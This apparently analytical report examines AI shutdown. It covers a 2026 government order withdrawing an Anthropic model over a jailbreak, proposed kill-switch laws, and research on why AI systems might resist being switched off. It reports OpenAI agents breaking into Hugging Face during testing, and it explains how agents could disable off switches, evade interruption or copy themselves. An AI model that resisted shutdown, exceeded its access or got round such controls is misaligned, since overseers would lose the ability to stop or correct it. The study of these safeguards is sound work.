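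The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. It covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside and outside the country. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July took ten days, probably because copies were running in many places, whereas Anthropic could simply refuse its customers' requests.

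The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had offered only spoken evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was mostly to ask Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Perez notes that the government has neither published the order nor stated its legal basis.

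Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

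If those results are right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because a hacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help elsewhere. The harm from waiting in the break-even rule would then be close to zero, so a disruptive shutdown would not have been justified even if officials were certain the jailbreak was real. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong reason to play the problem down. Officials may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about what the next one might unlock, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials disclosed no specific finding, so their decision is hard to judge.

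Anthropic also argued that no company can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It obeyed the order. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Export controls were also poorly suited to this job. The order depended on who was using the model, which Anthropic could not check, rather than on what they were doing with it, which its classifiers could at least partly detect. It also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to defend networks. An order to block the Amazon technique would have dealt with the reported problem with much less disruption.

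Anthropic eventually worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary also confirmed the lifting of the controls. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

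No one had published the conditions for restarting the models. The new classifier was presumably one condition, but Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether the models could have returned without these promises. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order look less necessary. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so the episode continued to affect users after it ended.

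### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Governments would have less need for such a power if companies could be relied on to stop on their own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

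That may well be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. Competition was always the most likely reason to break it, and a company is also most tempted to build something it cannot control when the race is close.

Anthropic's reasoning also supports legislation. If the problem with pausing is that rivals continue, a rule that binds every developer would remove much of that problem, at least within one country. In June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers.

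The government's other means of influence in June also depended on voluntary cooperation. It asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez traces the delay to agreements the company had made voluntarily. An executive order signed on 2 June would not have helped, because it does not settle who may order a halt and expressly does not require approval before a model's release.

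### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would give the federal government the power to stop AI systems. They argued that no law required developers to keep a working way to intervene if a system became dangerous, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

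The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only companies that run a powerful AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The present wording would probably not cover a company that only published a model for others to download, and might not cover one that kept its best model to itself.

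Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off all users
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down completely

The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. When writing them, it would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, twice as long as it would have for the binding rules.

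The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of incident is an unintended action by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds require no damage. They include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

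The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would check independently. After notice and a hearing, the company could be fined $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. The higher fine would ruin a company that only just met the revenue condition, since it would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which would be a more serious threat to one that large.

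A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and the request would count as refused if no reply came. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The official who ordered the stop would therefore be the first to review it, and a model might be off for a week before that review ended.

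The bill sets no conditions for restarting a model. An order need not have an end date, and a company would not know what it had to show before it could turn its model back on. This omission is surprising because, in June, working out how to restore Fable 5 took much longer than withdrawing it.

### Two incidents the bill might not cover

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the Secretary probably could not have used it in either case.

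The concern over Fable 5 was that people might trick it into helping them hack. No one had reported deaths or damage, and a model that follows a user's request is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own or hiding from a monitor. The Secretary could have argued that the developer did not intend such help, but by that reasoning almost every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

The Hugging Face break-in looks much more like a loss of control, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could make a good case that an attack on another company's computers is not part of any test, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and lawyers could spend days on the question while the agents kept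 running. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would fix this.

The reporting deadline would not have helped either. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the agents' attack lasted less than three days. OpenAI's 15 days would have started only when it learned that its own agents were responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

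### Emergency buttons in Congress

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This avoids giving officials a new power they might abuse. But the law would have made no difference at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and did not know it needed to.

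On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need kill switches in programs that analyse prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the subject. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

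Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early October.

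### California's recommendations

California came close to requiring a kill switch for AI models in 2024. A bill by state senator Scott Wiener would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He thought it might hold back innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026).

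On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered two state agencies to reconsider the idea of a kill switch with outside experts, though his order did not require one. The agencies were to examine whether a kill switch was technically feasible and how someone independent could keep checking that it worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

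The agencies' mid-November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers of large systems show they can shut those systems down. State officials could order an immediate stop if they had evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, they could do so only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger itself.

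Several of the recommendations improve on the federal bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Afterwards, the state's emergency office would investigate what had happened and revise its guidance. The requirement to lift the order is a kind of restart condition, but it does not specify who must prove that the danger has passed. If the state had to prove that a model was still dangerous, the model might return because officials could not do so.

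Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI.

None of this is law yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They do not return until 7 December, which leaves them about two weeks. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January if they miss that deadline.

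### The European stop button and Perez's survey

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The rule has not begun to apply. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

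Requiring a "safe state" is better than requiring only an off switch, as the train at Lac-Mégantic showed. But Perez points out that the law does not specify what a safe state is, who may stop a system and when, or who is responsible if nobody does. Article 14 also gives the button to the people using a system, so it resembles Kennedy's bill more than Lieu's.

| Measure | Who orders the stop | What justifies it | Restart condition | Status |
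|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Commerce Department | An unspecified security concern | None published | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | None | Introduced July 2026, not passed |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Imminent danger has passed | Draft legislation, November 2026 |
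| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Left to them | None | Applies from December 2027 |

Perez examined forty laws, bills, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. That proportion depends on which documents he chose, many of which may have had other purposes. His more informative finding is that none of the seven fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

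Perez finished his article six weeks before California published its recommendations, which partly address his last point. The AI Kill Switch Act covers preservation but not restarting.

### Whether officials would abuse the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers a government kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He told Reason magazine, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that officials were far more likely to misuse such a power than to stop an attack with it. He worries particularly about free speech, because people use these systems to find and publish information. Similar fears helped defeat a proposed emergency switch for the internet in 2010.

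Officials could misuse the power to shut down a model for political reasons, and the AI Kill Switch Act's broad trigger adds to that danger. Models often do things that their developers did not intend. An official who disliked a model's political answers could call one of these lapses a loss of control, and the model would stay off while the company appealed. The bill requires a proportionate response, but the same official would initially judge what was proportionate.

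But the June order showed that the government can already switch a model off without publishing its reasons or saying what law allows it. A statute that applied only in narrow circumstances, required a written record and gave quick access to a judge would leave less room for abuse. Congress would also have to require officials to use the new process instead of export controls, and the bill does not do this. Making each order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it would give further protection, because officials would have to defend their evidence while people still cared whether the shutdown was justified.

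Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and do no more. Knight Capital's experience supports him, since its own review had found that it complied with the Market Access Rule. Regular independent tests of the shutdown, which Newsom's order asked the experts to consider, would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper. Thierer is right that American law cannot control Chinese systems, but requiring American companies to be able to stop their models would burden them little until a shutdown is used, and should not put them far behind.

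### Services that depend on a model

Switching off a model also stops whatever depends on it. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro that the government could disrupt businesses' work overnight if it switched off models too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are most at risk because they tend to rely on the same few models.

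Fable 5's withdrawal is weak evidence that the disruption from switching off a model would be bearable. The model had been public for only three days, so few services could have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to remove. Officials might then have good reason to hesitate, just when the system was doing the most harm.

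The milder steps in the AI Kill Switch Act are a sensible answer. Moving a hospital to an earlier version of a model would usually do much less damage than cutting off its access, provided the earlier version did not have the same fault. But the department is required only to consider such measures when it writes its rules, and a fallback works only if the hospital has tried it beforehand. Few organisations seem ready. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time. Firms that depend on a model need to prepare as much as its maker does, but none of the American proposals clearly requires them to.

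### Attackers, and copies out of reach

Attackers can also target a shutdown switch meant for officials. Critics of the 2010 internet proposal warned that it would create a single point of failure. The hackers behind Triton tried to reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant. A hostile government that could switch off the models defending American networks might do so just before an attack.

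Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would order a company to shut down its model and the company would carry out the order, so there would be no federal switch for an attacker to seize. An attacker would have to break into the company's systems or trick its staff with a forged order. Companies can guard against forgery by confirming each order through a separate channel, which takes minutes. Break-ins are harder to rule out, but an intruder who can control a company's models could do worse things than turn them off.

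Attackers could also try to provoke a genuine shutdown order. In June, a single report of a jailbreak was enough to get a model withdrawn from all users. If officials keep acting on evidence that weak, a hostile state could find a minor flaw and make it look alarming enough for the American government to shut down a model, without having to steal a switch. Having independent experts test the evidence would reduce this risk, but they would need to work within hours.

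Copies that no company controls are harder to shut down, because an order to a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or thieves have copied. Charlotte Wilson, of the security company Check Point, told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data centres everywhere, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The AI Kill Switch Act would treat a system's unauthorised access to its own underlying data as a loss of control, but the company could no longer obey an order to stop the system if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

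The power is still useful despite this large gap. Customers could reach Fable 5 only through Anthropic and its cloud partners, so withdrawing it worked. Withdrawal would also work for other leading models that companies keep on servers under their control. An early shutdown could also prevent a system from copying itself, which is a reason not to wait for ten deaths before ordering one.

For copies that do escape, Perez proposes emergency authority over the infrastructure AI runs on, such as cloud services. A cloud company can cut off the computers a model is using without understanding the model. Modal did something similar in July, when it locked OpenAI's agents out of a customer's account. An emergency order would not reach a copy on a private computer or in another country, so Perez also wants essential services to have fallbacks that work without AI.

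## Designing AI systems that can be switched off

Operators can shut down an AI system only if it does not stop them. A capable system may have a reason to stop them, because it can rarely achieve a goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use co-author Stuart Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even without an instinct for survival, the robot would disable its off switch so that it could deliver the coffee, and almost any other task would give it the same reason. Some current models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this weak evidence about what an AI would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

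Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets designers three requirements. The system must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A system that does nothing meets the first two, so the difficulty is meeting all three together.

Researchers disagree about how many goals would lead an AI to resist shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose theorem Thorstad explains, considered an AI in a situation unlike any in its training. Some sets of rewards make shutting down the best choice there. In any such set, if the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state the AI could keep returning to, shutting down is no longer the best choice, provided the AI gives enough weight to future rewards. If there are many such states, most possible reward sets favour staying on.

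This predicts what the AI will do only if training is equally likely to produce any reward set that fits the training data. Thorstad finds that implausible, because models apply what they have learned to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's ordinary snakes alone will probably not take a rare white one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most variations of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave.

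These are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable. But developers want an off switch mainly in case training has gone wrong, so they cannot assume that training went well when they design the switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It has three options for an action whose value to the human is U. It can act immediately, which has an expected value of E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probability estimates. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

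A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)],

which is the same average with every harmful outcome replaced by zero. It can never be lower than E[U] or 0, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

For example, the robot might estimate that an action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −20.

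| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

The robot assigns a fairly high probability to the action being good, but disabling the switch would still lower its expected payoff by one point. The human's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information about U. A lightning strike that switched the robot off would give it no such information, so the robot would still have a reason to protect itself from lightning.

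Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful, waiting is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This exceeds 8.5 only while e is below about 0.095. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, it will defer only to a human who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time, and if it puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent. A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a human who never errs.

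Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident AI would apply the same reasoning to competent adults.

Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its reason to wait but eventually makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U, the value of its action to the human, only from the human. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

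The human and the robot may also know different things. An AI that has read a log its operator has not seen, for instance, may expect the operator to stop it by mistake. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI in this position may avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and both want the same outcome, and some obvious remedies can make this worse. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that, if four conditions hold, an agent of this kind shuts down when asked. One condition is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, though false alarms are common with almost every kind of stop. Another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

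### An error in the robot's values

Carey had earlier raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which considers an AI that is wrong, rather than just unsure, about what people could want. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and can advise the AI. But in one game out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI assigns a value of 54 to the −50 outcome. The faulty AI calculates an expected value of at least 2 for the risky action whatever the human advises, so it always chooses that action.

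Letting the human tell the AI to shut down does not help. The faulty AI treats the command as information about which version of the risky action it faces, and it rates both versions as better than being off. One game in 20 ends in a loss of 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the human would do better not to play.

Carey then gives the human a switch that overrides the AI's choice. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the AI down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, the faulty version takes that route and the game becomes a losing one again.

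Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the robot starts with the right beliefs. A robot that assigns zero probability to the truth about what people want cannot learn it from a press of the switch. This seriously limits the proposal, because people most need an off switch when another part of the system has failed. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, such as one small piece of code that engineers have verified, rather than on everything the AI believes about human values.

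### Paying the system to accept shutdown

Under utility indifference, which Nate Soares and colleagues studied in 2015, the designer adds a reward for shutting down that equals whatever the AI expects to gain by carrying on. An AI that expects 10 points from finishing its work also gets 10 points for shutting down, so it gains nothing by resisting. This works even if the AI has the wrong values and the 10 points come from a mistaken goal.

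A tiny advantage can upset this balance. In the simplest version, the designer sets the compensating reward according to what the AI expects when it reaches the point where someone could press the button. Carey points out that the AI may gain by never reaching that point. If it could dismantle the button and use the parts for something worth 0.1 points, it would expect 10.1 points instead of 10. It would also have no firm reason to give an off switch to any AI it builds.

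The designer could instead match the reward to what the AI would get by avoiding the button. The AI would then be indifferent, so its goals would no longer determine what it does. The designer could resolve this by telling it to obey the human whenever it is indifferent, but Carey notes that it would then defer to the human at every decision that could affect shutdown. That removes much of the point of building an autonomous system.

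### Learning that ignores interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its operators if they keep interrupting it. "Safely Interruptible Agents," a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses this problem.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering by a short route, but staff stop it there half the time, and then it earns nothing. A longer route, where nobody stops it, always earns 7. A robot that judges routes by their average reward values the short one at 5 and learns to take the long one. Q-learning, a common training method, values each move by the best action that could follow it rather than the action that did. It treats an interruption as a different action forced on the robot, so the short route keeps its value of 10. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes such learners as effectively disregarding the possibility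 that somebody will later change what they do.

Orseau and Armstrong's method works only with some kinds of learning, and only if interruptions are not too frequent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it also answers a different question from theirs. It establishes when interruptions do not distort what a system learns, but not whether the finished system will let someone turn it off. An AI that can plan might read about its off switch and disable it even if it has never been interrupted. A robot that ignores the possibility of shutdown also has no reason to keep the switch working, and might unplug it to use the socket for something else.

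### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's theorems help explain why the problem is so hard to fix with small changes. In the first, which Thorstad restates, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes several ordinary assumptions about the agent's preferences, including that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. He also assumes that the agent plans ahead by predicting its own later choices and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

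An agent like this will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Thornley's results suggest that such agents will often interfere even when this means giving up other things they value. In an earlier abstract for *The Shutdown Problem*, he writes that more patient agents will give up more to do it. This makes it harder to design agents for long projects, which need patience.

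Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the human's request. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to stay on but shut down when someone asks. An urgent request also warns the AI that carrying on may be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes will care whether it defies the request. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will not always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

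His argument gives good reason to expect many systems to comply, but not Carey's faulty AI, which still assigns the disaster an expected value of 54 points after receiving the warning. Thorstad would ask for evidence that such severe errors are likely. Little such evidence exists, but a kill switch is worth having even if the fault it guards against is rare.

### Preferences with gaps

The first theorem applies only if the agent prefers one outcome to the other. Thornley therefore proposes an agent that cannot rank a longer working life against a shorter one, and so prefers neither. It would still prefer a good result to a bad one achieved in the same amount of time.

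An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a pound more, but someone who cannot decide between law and music will probably still be undecided after the law firm offers an extra pound. Under utility indifference, a small gain from dismantling the shutdown button would make the agent prefer to dismantle it, but the same gain should not sway an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences.

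Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents on this principle in simple grid games. The agents collected coins and could reach a button that made the game last longer. The researchers scored how evenly each agent varied the length of its games, using the formula

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. They also compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

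Thorstad's main criticism is that the new kind of agent collects less reward. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten. An ordinary agent learns to play the long game and gets ten coins, whereas the new kind plays each game half the time and averages 5.5. It would still play the short game half the time if the long one offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares only games of the same length. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and thinks nobody should accept it without better evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown.

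The same behaviour raises a safety problem, because an agent that chooses shorter and longer runs equally often will delay its shutdown half the time when delaying has no downside for it. Having no preference for staying on gives the agent less reason to resist its operators, but it does not give it a reason to obey them. Success in small grid games is also weak evidence of how large AI models would behave.

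### Putting obedience first

An agent penalised 1,000 points for disobeying a shutdown command will still disobey if it expects to gain 1,001 by carrying on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, addresses this problem. As Perez explains their result, no finite penalty is always enough, so the command to shut down has to rank above every other goal, however much is at stake.

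The surrounding infrastructure must also be able to cope with the change to a safe state, which it could not do at Lac-Mégantic. An AI that obeys every shutdown command would stop even while controlling dangerous equipment, so its designers need to give that equipment a safe way to stop.

An AI that obeys commands creates another risk if it cannot tell who is giving them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should therefore come through a channel that verifies the sender, though the check must be quick enough for an emergency.

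### A system that tries to shut itself down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal. If the AI cannot shut itself down, its second goal is to do the work people give it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had discussed a similar idea earlier.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments that keep a program away from other systems. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, and put an off button between them. If the AI can break out of the inner sandbox, it presses the button and stops, so its own ability triggers a shutdown that the designers committed to in advance. Otherwise, it continues its work.

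Designers have to match the ways an AI can shut itself down to the abilities that worry them. If they fear that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a page that shuts it down the first time it visits, and give it the address. If they fear that it will manipulate people, they can give it puzzles about what other people are thinking that shut it down when solved. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating someone, so that the AI solves them first.

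Carey had shown that a large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working AI stop immediately, which leaves the human with nothing. Conitzer avoids this by keeping the button out of a weaker AI's reach. He also sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous systems, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- every dangerous ability has a weaker forerunner that is enough to reach the button
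- developers test an AI at that weaker stage before building a dangerous one
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button
- developers then stop building stronger systems

Conitzer does not claim that these will hold. The second fails if abilities improve in a sudden jump. The third may fail because an AI that wants to be off could reach that goal in a harmful way, such as building other AIs to make sure it stays off or doing damage so that people shut it down. The AI also has to shut down quickly. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) is too weak here, because an agent that resists shutdown for a while can still count as not resisting if it shuts down later. The AI could do a great deal in the meantime. Conitzer would tell it to stop quickly and with little effect on the world, but admits that such instructions are hard to make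 precise.

The last assumption depends on the developers, who would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on after it had shut itself down. OpenAI gave in to a similar temptation when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Conitzer accepts that a restart might be reasonable once developers have studied the shutdown, but his scheme includes no condition for restarting.

Another danger is that people could depend on an AI for years before it works out how to reach the button, so Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. He presents the scheme as an addition to other safeguards. It is more convincing in that role, because it could catch some dangerous systems even if designers failed to anticipate others.

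### Revoking credentials

Since none of these designs can yet guarantee that an AI will accept shutdown, Perez argues for stops that do not need its cooperation. To send an email, for example, a model only produces a request, and separate, ordinary software with access to the account sends the message. The operator can revoke that software's password, close the account or cut the connection, whatever the model produces.

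Revoking an agent's access is fast and can be selective. An operator can block an agent from a bank account and let it keep drafting letters. But operators can only revoke access they know about. In July, OpenAI's agents used keys left over from earlier attacks to get back into a server. An agent that has copied a password or opened its own account can likewise continue elsewhere until someone finds and cancels that access.

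The agent must also be unable to change the controls. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights over that server, and an agent with such rights over the system that issues passwords could give itself new ones. Carey found the same weakness in the override switch, which fails if the AI can find a way around it.

### Shutting down the data centre

Cutting the power to a data centre halts every copy of a model running there, including copies nobody has noticed. If only the network connection is cut, the copies keep running but are isolated from the outside world. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assess the technology for doing this and for milder controls, such as limiting the connections between chips. They rate data-centre controls "High" for readiness, meaning that there are no technical obstacles. They give the same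 rating to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, which an authority would need to do to find the machines before switching them off. These ratings are preliminary estimates, and technical readiness does not mean that anyone has the legal power or the staff to use the controls.

Shutting down a data centre does not stop copies of an AI running elsewhere. It also cannot undo what the AI has already started on other systems, such as a program it has installed on another company's server. Many customers may share a data centre, so cutting the power could take down a hospital's records along with the AI. Disconnecting only the affected machines does less damage, but operators then need to know which ones the AI is using. If they are unsure, they have to choose between leaving some copies running and halting other people's work.

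### Off-switches in chips

A switch built into the chips could work without anyone entering the building. For example, a chip might run only while it holds a valid digital permit that expires after a short time. This dead-man's switch would stop a stolen chip when its permit ran out, even if nobody knew where the chip was.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls built into chips "Low", their grade for technology without working prototypes. They gave the same grade to checking that new chips contain the controls as specified. Chips already in use could not be switched off this way unless they had suitable controls, and a country outside the scheme could make chips without them.

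If permits lasted a day, a runaway system could keep going for up to 24 hours after the authority stopped renewing them, long enough for the agents at Hugging Face to carry out thousands of actions. One-minute permits would stop the system much sooner, but a brief fault in the permit service could then halt every chip that relied on it. Whoever controlled the service could also halt the chips deliberately. Using separate services for different groups of chips would limit the damage, but an authority would then have to coordinate them in an emergency.

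Home computers are especially hard to cover with data-centre or chip controls. Barnett and colleagues rate controls on consumer hardware "Low" too, and hope to exempt such machines unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous ones need little computing power. Designers could in theory make a model that runs only on particular chips, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere, but this is also at the lowest level of readiness. Keeping the most capable models on company servers needs no new technology and preserves the chance to use the other ways of stopping them.

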